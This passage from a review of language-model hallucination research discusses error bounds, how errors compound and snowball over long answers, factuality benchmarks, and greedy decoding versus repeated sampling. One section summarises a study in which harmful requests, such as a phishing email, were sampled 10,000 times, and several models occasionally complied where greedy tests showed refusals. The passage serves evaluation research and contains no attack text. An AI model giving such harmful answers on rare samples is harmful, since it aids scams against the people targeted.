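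Developers usually train a model further after pretraining before they release it, and this later training can break the link. Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations persist after later training partly because benchmarks reward guessing.

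### Testing the link with one-off facts

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested an earlier version of the bound, which did not account for prompts or "I don't know" answers. The researchers began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 of its own. The researchers varied how often training records repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

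They then fine-tuned four small transformer models (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies, with one-off shares from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower shares again went with fewer hallucinations. To test the role of calibration, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, which made the model overconfident about those facts. For T5-Small, this cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40% without making its prompted answers less accurate. But late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced their hallucination rate by only 8–10%.

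The link between hallucination and one-off facts looks well supported in these settings, but the effect of deliberate miscalibration depends on the model. Miao and Kearns tested small models trained on artificial data. They averaged hallucination rates over everything the models generated and didn't measure how often a model gets one particular fact wrong.

### Small errors in long answers

Errors can add up over the tokens of a long answer just as they do over its facts. Suppose each token, regardless of what came before, has a probability e of introducing an error that later tokens can't correct. An answer of n tokens then stays true with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, the same formula as for n error-free samples. At e = 10⁻⁴, an answer of 10,000 tokens goes wrong 63% of the time.

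*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) credits the simplifying assumptions to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and points out that the formula also gives reason for optimism. Cutting the per-token error rate e a hundredfold makes the length at which half of all answers are still error-free about a hundred times longer. That length is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), or 69 tokens at e = 1% and about 6,900 at e = 10⁻⁴.

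Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that all tokens carry the same risk. They separate k "key" tokens, such as names and dates, from the rest, whose error rate they expect to approach zero as context builds up:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k)

For a 1,000-token answer with an error rate of 0.1% per token, the simple formula gives a 37% chance that the whole answer is correct. If only 90 of those tokens can be wrong, at the same rate, the chance is 91%.

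The distinction is sensible, but the numbers are uncertain. Arbuzov and colleagues take their estimate of about 9% from research on tokens that depend on distant context, which are not necessarily the tokens that state facts. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in the formula together. They also suggest that k grows more slowly than n, which may hold for an argument with a few crucial steps but is harder to defend for a biography that adds new facts in every sentence.

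The assumption that errors are permanent is just as important. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption by requiring that adding text never brings a wrong answer closer to a right one. But real text can correct an error. A model may write "1848" and then change it to "1849", and a judge who looks only at the final answer would accept the answer.

### Whether one mistake leads to another

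Errors may also not be independent, because each new token depends on the text so far. If a wrong treaty year has a probability of 0.01 and the model then reliably writes a paragraph consistent with it, the different versions of that false paragraph together have a probability of nearly 0.01.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Mistakes already in a conversation can have a similar effect. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), researchers gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions along with earlier wrong answers, and more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

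Evidence from long factual answers is more mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% in 100-word answers to 90.5% in 500-word answers. To test whether early errors caused the decline, they planted a false detail, such as a wrong birth date, in the first sentence. Later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% without the planted error. The decline seemed to occur mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably, since accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher when 400 words covered two topics instead of one.

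Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so these results don't settle what happens after a rare sampled error. A wrong birth date is also a mild test, since few later facts in a biography depend on it.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a stronger effect. In Qwen3 models, a false claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion parameters. The paper's conclusion that larger models are less reliable holds only for the relative rise in error rate over an answer. On one benchmark, the smallest model's error rate rose by 14%, from 63% to about 72%, while the 32-billion-parameter model's rose by 153%, but only from 11% to about 28%.

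The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. Zhao and colleagues call error propagation weak because the correlation between neighbouring errors was only about 0.1. With about 9% of facts wrong, that correlation implies an error probability of roughly 18% after a false fact and 8% after a true one, a larger ratio than Chakrabarti's. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant correlation beyond the next fact, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Neighbouring claims may also both be wrong simply because they concern something the model hasn't learned.

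Chakrabarti tried to isolate the effect by intervening between a false claim and the next one. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to find tokens on which the two models' probabilities differed unusually, then made those tokens less likely while keeping the average disagreement constant. This prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. The result shows that token choices after the first error matter, though the stronger model's knowledge may account for some of the improvement.

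Sinha and colleagues had more control over the errors, but their task involved no factual recall. Models looked up numbers in a supplied list and kept a running total, while the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Models made more new mistakes at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong totals, and even models with over 200 billion parameters showed the effect. However, the accuracy of Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. A long factual answer offers less protection because later sentences usually have to build on earlier ones.

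## What hallucination benchmarks measure

A hallucination benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. Its headline figure is usually the share of all answers graded correct. It is useful for ranking models but contains almost no information about errors that a model makes once in thousands of answers, partly because benchmark designers look for questions that models often get wrong.

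### The tests in use

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used test of short factual answers. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), each with a single answer that should not change over time. A language model judge compares each response with the reference answer and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A plain "I don't know" counts as not attempted, but a false guess counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. In the treaty example, the judge would mark "I am not sure, but maybe 1848" as incorrect.

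OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest in the 2024 paper, answering 42.7% of the questions correctly. When Kalai and colleagues ran the test in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro got 71%, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 37%.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) was designed to fix flaws in SimpleQA, which included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, wrong reference answers, and a disproportionate number of questions about dates. It cuts the set to 1,000 questions and accepts numerical answers within a given range. Models that can search the web get almost every question right, so the benchmark is only useful for testing what a model can recall without searching. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese-language counterpart to SimpleQA.

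*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests. In Parametric, the model must answer short questions from memory, while in Search it can use a search engine. In Multimodal, it answers questions about images. Grounding measures faithfulness to a source: the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must write a long answer, such as a summary, based only on that document. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Grounding score in December 2025, at 74.2%.

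The table also includes ERRORQUAKE-10K, a test of error severity by Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*. The SimpleQA row describes the 2026 run.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Decoding setting and answers per question | Judge | "I don't know" | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short facts from memory | 4,326 | Service defaults; two answers, averaged | GPT-4.1 | Separate grade | 71% correct (Gemini 3 Pro) |
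| SimpleQA Verified | Short facts from memory | 1,000 | Standard settings of each model's interface; number of answers not stated | GPT-4.1 | Separate grade | 55.3% correct (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| FACTS Parametric | Short facts from memory | 2,104 | Not given with the scores | Gemini 2.5 Pro, three grades per answer | Separate grade | 76.4% correct (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| FACTS Search | Facts that need a web search | 1,884 | Not given with the scores | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Separate grade | 83.8% correct (Gemini 3 Pro) |
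| FACTS Multimodal | Questions about images | About 1,500 | Not given with the scores | AI model using a human-written list of facts | Fails, because it omits the essential facts | 46.9% correct (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| ERRORQUAKE-10K | Factual questions in eight fields | 10,000 | Greedy decoding | Two models from a pool of eight | No level of its own on the severity scale | 58.6% wrong (DeepSeek-V3.2) |

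The three grades in the Parametric row are repeated samples from the judge, not from the model under test. Haas and colleagues similarly had their judge grade each answer ten times at temperature 2 while they were improving it, and read the answers on which the grades disagreed most. Both teams used repeated sampling to measure the judge's randomness, and the same technique would work on the tested model's answers.

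Long answers need a different score because a single answer can contain dozens of facts. *Long-form factuality in large language models* describes LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, and SAFE, an automated judge that checks individual facts against search results. The score combines the percentage of facts that the search results support with the number of facts relative to the length a user would want. The number of facts is included because a model could otherwise score perfectly by stating a single correct fact.

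### What a score estimates

When a benchmark scores one answer to each of N questions, the error rate estimates the mean of pᵢ, the probability that the model answers question i wrongly at the tester's decoding setting.

The score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

For 4,326 questions, the score's standard deviation is at most 0.76 percentage points, which supports Wei and colleagues' expectation that SimpleQA results will vary little between runs. The standard deviation is largest when every pᵢ is 0.5, meaning that the model has a 50% chance of error on every question. Even that model would score between 48.5% and 51.5% in 95% of runs, so a stable score is not evidence that the answers are stable.

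A second run often reveals questions that the model gets wrong about half the time, but almost never reveals a rare error. If the model answers a question wrongly with probability p, the chance that its two grades differ is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for p = 0.5 but only 0.02% for p = 10⁻⁴.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports test–retest reliability, a measure of agreement between repeated runs, for two benchmarks. TruthfulQA is an older test built around popular misconceptions, and AA-Omniscience is a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis. Through the programming interface (API) that benchmarks normally use, GPT-5.4 Thinking had a reliability of 98.5% on TruthfulQA and 90.2% on AA-Omniscience. In the chatbot interface, its reliability was 92.4% and 86.2%. Chatbot users thus get less repeatable results than API benchmark runs suggest.

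The form of the prompt also affects which questions a model gets wrong. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice questions, in 32 configurations that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Under a single configuration, the reliability of a question's measured difficulty was at most 0.65 for every model, which means that at least 35% of the variation in grades between questions came from something other than stable differences in difficulty. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. ARC-Easy is not a hallucination test, but hallucination tests also grade answers as right or wrong, so I would be wary of treating the questions a model fails in one run as a list of its weak spots.

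### How question selection removes rare errors

SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. If each answer had an error probability of 10⁻⁴, the question would have had a 0.04% chance of passing this filter. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues then discarded questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly. Cheng and colleagues used an even stricter filter for FACTS Parametric, keeping only questions that none of five open-weight models answered correctly.

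Such filtering makes sense for ranking models, because a test on which every model scores 99.9% can't distinguish between them. Haas and colleagues regard TruthfulQA as already saturated. But the filters also remove most of the questions that a model nearly always gets right, and those questions could reveal rare hallucinations. Benchmarks will regain some of them as models improve, since a current model may only occasionally miss a question that GPT-4 usually got wrong in 2024.

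Gemini 3 Pro did not correctly answer 29% of SimpleQA questions, but because of the selection, this figure also doesn't directly measure its error rate on everyday questions. That rate could be far lower, though it could be higher for some kinds of request, such as long biographies, which SimpleQA doesn't include.

Grading mistakes also limit how low an error rate a benchmark can measure. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark's questions have a wrong or ambiguous reference answer, which is 300 times an error rate of 10⁻⁴. Their automated judge was more reliable, disagreeing with a human reader on 2 of 300 grades.

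Judges are less accurate on harder material. In FACTS Multimodal, the judge flagged 78% of the answers in which human raters found a contradiction, but only 63% of the answers it flagged had one. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts and was right in 76 of 100 disagreements that the researchers examined. This implies it misjudged about 7% of facts (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus any on which it and the annotators made the same mistake. That may be accurate enough to compare models with error rates of 10% and 20%, but rare false statements would be hard to distinguish from the judge's own errors.

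### SimpleQA's hundred repeats

Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1. The answers probably contain many occasional errors. They left these out of their analysis because they were studying calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

For each question, the analysis groups identical answers and keeps only the most frequent one. It then checks whether answers that appear more often are more likely to be correct. It therefore captures persistent errors but discards occasional ones. If a model gives the right year 99 times and a wrong year once, the analysis records one correct answer with a frequency of 99% and drops the wrong year. If the counts are reversed, it records a wrong answer with a frequency of 99%.

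For o1-preview, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched its accuracy. Among questions where that answer came up about 90 times in 100, it was right about 90% of the time. This helps someone who plans to sample many answers and keep the most common. It doesn't show how likely a user who asks once is to get a false answer, because the remaining answers could be false, correct in different words, or refusals. The researchers matched answers as exact strings, so "Paris" and "Paris, France" may count as different answers.

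As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gives only false answers can also have no calibration error, if it states 0% confidence in each one. A model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most influential benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards, covering areas such as science, mathematics and programming. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer that may contain hallucinations.

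SimpleQA counts wrong answers separately from unanswered questions, but people often quote only its accuracy figure. OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%), but it gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer 63.2%. FACTS Parametric reports refusals and accuracy on attempted questions, but its main figure is plain accuracy.

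Kalai and colleagues then tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple remedy. A model answers twice, and the same model judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the user gets "I don't know". Subtracting the score with a one-point penalty for errors from the score without one gives the share of wrong answers:

| Model | Correct, without and with the remedy | Wrong, without and with the remedy |
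|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The remedy removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about leaderboard position would reject it. Most of the remaining errors were ones the model repeated. These made up about two thirds of all errors for Claude Opus 4.5 and about one third for the other three models.

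They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. When the prompt stated the rule, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, refusing cannot raise the score, so the researchers changed the remedy to have the model pick the better of its two answers. Without the remedy, all four models had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

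Stating the rule makes the test less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be. It also does little about rare errors. A model with a 99.99% chance of giving the right year should answer at any of these penalties, and refusing would be better only if L exceeded 9,999. The two-answer remedy is more promising for rare errors. If two answers are independent and each has an error probability of 10⁻⁴, a false first answer will nearly always be followed by a correct second one, and a reliable judge will notice the conflict. SimpleQA can't confirm this because it has so few errors of that kind.

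### Changing the prompt

A model can keep the same accuracy while changing many of its answers. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. They tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and varied the prompts, for example by shuffling the answer options. They report two measures:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of questions on which at least two prompt versions lead to different answers.
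- **Self-consistency** is the chance, for one question, that two randomly chosen prompt versions lead to the same answer.

On Med-HALT, a medical test, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both about 35% accurate, and their accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between prompt versions. But Llama2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions and Llama3 on 31%. On TruthfulQA, they changed their answers on only 22% and 17% of the questions, and most errors persisted across prompts, as one would expect from a test of misconceptions that appear often in training text.

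Whether an error is persistent or inconsistent matters for choosing a remedy. In one case about treating a pregnant woman, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, no matter how the researchers ordered the options. Measuring the model's uncertainty would not expose such an error. Ganesh and colleagues found that four common detection methods were better at separating consistent answers from inconsistent ones than correct answers from wrong ones. Giving models retrieved Wikipedia text reduced errors overall, but it also made some persistent errors inconsistent, because different wordings of the prompt retrieved different documents.

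Prompt multiplicity differs from the per-prompt error probability. The researchers did not sample answers. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability after an adjustment for length, which hides occasional errors just as greedy decoding does. Their cutoff for a consistent question was a self-consistency of 0.8. With two competing answers, a question meets this cutoff if the less common answer appears for at most 11% of the prompt versions, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.8. A model could therefore give a false answer to one prompt version in ten and still count as consistently correct. Ambiguity has no such tolerance, but it depends on how many versions the tester tries, and it can rise but not fall as the tester adds more.

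### The severity of errors

A wrong publication date and an invented court ruling each count as one error in an ordinary score. Wang's ERRORQUAKE-10K grades errors from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, where 0 is correct and the top two levels are fabrications. To summarise the results for each of 21 open models, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b × m

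Here N(M ≥ m) is the number of errors of severity m or higher, and a smaller b means severe errors make up more of the total. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions wrongly, but their values of b were 0.655 and 1.122. Over the range where the formula fits, each one-point rise in severity divides the number of errors by about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 for Ministral-14B.

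Two models with the same error rate can clearly differ in how severe their errors are, and a benchmark that reported severity would be more useful to a hospital or a law firm. The detailed numbers are less certain. Wang reports that 85 of 210 model pairs had similar error rates but clearly different values of b when scored by human consensus, and 31 when scored by AI judges. But the human study covered 519 answers from 15 models, which form only 105 pairs, so the count of 31 seems more reliable. Wang also reports using 10,000 questions, but 100 questions for each combination of five difficulty levels and eight fields would total 4,000.

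Wang reports that several planned checks failed. When Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, the resulting ranking of models barely agreed with the original. Extrapolating from errors on easy questions predicted the number of severe errors on hard ones to within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models. The finding that larger models have relatively more severe errors also reversed when Wang fitted the formula from a fixed severity level instead of choosing one for each model.

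"Tail" in this work refers to severity, so a "tail event" may be common. Wang used greedy decoding, so the test cannot detect a fabrication that appears once in 10,000 samples, even though such an error may matter more than a frequent small one. A full account of risk would need the probability and severity of each error, and none of these benchmarks measures both for a single prompt.

### Requiring every answer to be right

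*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing reliability directly. Its 544 prompts are tasks most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

The researchers compare two kinds of score. Pass@k counts a success if at least one of k attempts is right, while pass^k requires all k to be right. The family version of pass^k also requires consistency across the variants in a family. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and every family got at least one correct answer. When the researchers required consistent success, the average for these five models fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes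 the best score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

A drop of this size can occur without unusual instability. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right will get four in a row right 88.5% of the time. The stricter score makes an error rate of a few per cent visible to someone who would consider 97% nearly perfect. It is also more relevant to an automated process that needs many correct steps.

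The benchmark still can't reliably detect rare errors. If each answer has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being wrong, four answers to a prompt will all be correct 99.96% of the time. Asking all 544 prompts four times produces 2,176 answers, with only a 20% chance that any of them contains such an error. The selection problem also applies, because each original prompt was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Most of the failures also aren't hallucinations about facts, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

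### The case for one answer at one setting

For estimating an average, one answer per question is the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose a tester draws Q questions at random from a large pool and takes k answers to each. The variance of the estimated error rate is

V(between) / Q + V(within) / (Qk)

where V(between) is the variance of the error probability across questions and V(within) is the average of p(1 − p). Asking more questions shrinks both terms, while repeating questions shrinks only the second. Say half the questions in the pool have an error probability of 0.1 and half have 0.9. Then 4,000 questions asked once give a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, while 1,000 questions asked four times give about 1.4. A team that only wants to know which of two models is more accurate should write more questions.

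A single setting also makes results easier to compare and reproduce. Under greedy decoding, another team with the same model weights should get nearly the same answers and can check individual grades. Default settings are closer to what users get, but they differ between developers and may change without notice. Testing every model at five temperatures would give five rankings, and developers could advertise the one that favored their model.

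Cost is the third reason, but a weaker one than it first appears. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 testing four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice under each of five scoring instructions, for a total of about 173,000 answers at roughly 1.6 cents each, including grading. At that price, collecting 30,000 answers to every SimpleQA question would cost about $2.1 million per model. That many answers would give a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 error on any given question. Collecting 100 answers to each question, as Wei and colleagues did, would cost about $7,000. A developer could afford that for a major release, and publishing the number of false answers to each question, instead of only the most common answer, would expose many errors that occur around 1% of the time.

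## Experiments that ask the same question many times

Most experiments that repeat a factual question take a hundred samples or fewer, which is enough to find errors that occur in a few per cent of answers. The clearest comparison between one greedy answer and 10,000 samples covers harmful requests, and its results don't directly apply to false facts. Many factual errors appear in most samples, so a single answer is usually enough to expose them.

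### Greedy scores and sampled scores

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with full sampling on seven benchmarks, taking 16 to 128 samples per question from GPT-4-Turbo and six smaller open models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of these models on tests of academic knowledge (MMLU-Redux), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

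| Model | MMLU-Redux, greedy and sampled | GSM8K, greedy and sampled | HumanEval, greedy and sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6, 82.4 | 84.5, 83.8 | 89.6, 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.8, 50.7 | 67.6, 64.4 | 58.5, 31.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 64.4, 61.7 | 83.5, 72.0 | 67.7, 48.2 |

Greedy decoding scored higher on most tasks. A developer who tested Qwen2-7B on school mathematics with greedy decoding and released it with full sampling would see wrong answers rise from 16.5% to 28%. The decoding method can also change which model ranks higher. On hard technical requests, Qwen2-7B scored higher than Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 against 23.5) but lower under sampling (16.1 against 18.4).

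The gaps were much smaller on MMLU-Redux, the test in the table closest to factual recall. Answers can still change from run to run when the averages are similar, and the spread of the sampled scores gives a rough idea of how many do. GPT-4-Turbo's score had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points over 32 runs of 3,000 questions. If p is the chance of a wrong answer to a given question, the formula for a benchmark score's variation gives an average p(1 − p) of about 0.055 across questions. The average of p is 0.176, so the average of p², the chance that two answers to the same question are both wrong, is about 0.12. After one wrong answer, the chance that a second sample is also wrong is therefore 0.12 / 0.176, or about 68%. The same calculation gives about 70% for Llama-3-8B. Both estimates could easily be off by eight points, but they suggest that most errors on this test recur and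 a substantial minority don't.

On one mathematics problem, Qwen2-7B gave the right answer under greedy decoding but a wrong answer in 89% of 128 samples. The task was to find how many classes a boy could miss, after paying $60 for ten karate classes, before his cost exceeded $10 per class. The greedy answer, 4, was correct but looks lucky, because the model's written reasoning shows that it subtracted a price of 6 dollars from 10 classes. A greedy test would count this problem as solved, although nearly nine in ten users of a fully sampled system would get a wrong answer.

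Song and colleagues found no sign that larger models vary less. Training on human preferences reduced variation in several tasks, but lower variation doesn't guarantee better answers. Two of the training methods they tried also lowered accuracy on MMLU.

### Ten thousand answers to harmful requests

Angell and colleagues looked for much rarer outputs. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers gave each request to five models and collected one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at temperature 1 from each. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

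| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy test found 5 risky requests, while repeated sampling found about 232. This is strong evidence that a greedy test can miss most of the prompts that a model sometimes fails on.

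The right-hand column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, so a request counts once whether it produced one or 9,000. Llama-3.1-8B gave 3.13 million answers in total, and the 74% figure guarantees only that at least 232 of them, or about 0.007%, were harmful. The true share of harmful answers could be far higher, but it can't be determined from this column. The samples also differ from the greedy answer in both number and temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

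With so many answers per request, the judge's false alarms matter too. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer on 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. But a false-alarm rate of 2 in 100,000 would produce Olmo-3-7B's entire 17.9%, so the judge's rate on that model's answers was probably no higher. If the judge is about as accurate on Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms explain only a small part of the 74%.

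These results concern failures to refuse. Safety training makes a model less likely to give answers it could otherwise give, whereas a false fact, such as a wrong treaty year, usually reflects something the model learned badly or never learned. The share of factual questions with a rare wrong answer could therefore be higher or lower than the shares in the table. Angell and colleagues did sample hallucinations, but only on 20 leading prompts, to test their method for estimating rare probabilities, and they didn't compare the samples with greedy answers in that test.

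### Errors that return on most samples

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied factual errors that models give high probability. They asked 22,267 trivia and encyclopedia questions of five pairs of models, each a base model and a version further trained to follow instructions, under greedy decoding. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the instruction-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. Two human annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493 as real hallucinations.

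The researchers then drew ten samples for each of 1,000 confident errors from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

| Temperature | Same false answer (Mistral, Qwen) | Right answer (Mistral, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2%, 96.1% | 1.2%, 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6%, 86.8% | 3.8%, 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4%, 72.3% | 7.1%, 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1%, 49.5% | 12.4%, 10.8% |

The paper describes the middle column both as the share of samples that repeated the false answer and as the share of errors that kept returning. The first reading is doubtful at temperature 1. If a four-token answer's token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.95, full sampling should repeat it in about 81% of samples (0.95⁴), well above 44% or 50%. Lower figures are easier to explain if the column gives the share of errors that all ten samples repeated, because even an answer with a probability of 92% would appear ten times in a row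 only 43% of the time.

On either reading, these errors mostly persist at common temperatures, and a test with one answer per question would catch most of them. But the sample contains only errors chosen for their high probability. Such confident errors made up about 11% of Mistral's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen's. The rest had lower probabilities and should change more often, so the table doesn't represent hallucinations in general.

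A high-probability error can also depend on how someone asks the question. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They then placed each question in a new context, such as a message from a child who needs help with a school project, and used greedy decoding again. Some of the answers were now wrong, and in between 10% and 40% of these hallucinations, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

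The high-certainty errors also overlapped between two quite different contexts more than chance would predict, so random noise is unlikely to explain them. For Mistral on trivia questions, the overlap (the number of errors shared by both contexts divided by the number that appeared in either) was 28%, against 5% for randomly chosen hallucinations.

Five correct samples are compatible with an error probability as high as 45%, so they do not show that a model reliably knows a fact. Some errors may be very unlikely under the original wording of a prompt but likely under another. Testers would find such errors much sooner by trying a few different wordings than by sampling the original prompt thousands of times.

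### Right answers that greedy decoding misses

Repeated sampling can also produce correct answers where the greedy answer is wrong. In Huang and colleagues' test, the correct name appeared at temperature 1 for 11–12% of the confident errors. The models seem to have replaced one false answer with another more often than with the correct one, which limits the value of asking again.

Refusals can be unstable too. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared a nearly greedy answer at temperature 0.1 with several samples at temperature 1. For some questions, the model declined to answer at the low temperature but answered in at least one of the samples at temperature 1. A tester using only the low temperature would record "I don't know" and never grade the guess that some users would receive.

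*Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate, yet never produced it in 1,000 samples. By the rule of three, the chance of producing it in any one sample was probably below 0.3% at that sampling setting. For such a question, taking the most common answer from many samples would still give a wrong answer.

Researchers who want to know what a model usually says need far fewer samples. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) takes eight answers per question, because a single answer could misclassify a fact by chance, and then counts the facts that score above 0.5 across the eight. That cutoff suits a study of general knowledge, but it hides a wrong answer that appears only once or twice among the eight.

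### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the measure used by Farquhar and colleagues, detects likely hallucinations by checking whether a few samples disagree in meaning. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. It then calculates

entropy = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C and the sum runs over all groups. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.33, five to five gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The system flags a question when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

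The method works best when a model makes up a different answer each time. Researchers often measure its success by the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would get 50%. Ji and colleagues got 79% for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, but only 53% for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about less famous subjects. Among the high-probability answers in Huang and colleagues' study, a related check that measures agreement between ten samples got 52–54%, because the wrong answers were about as consistent as the right ones.

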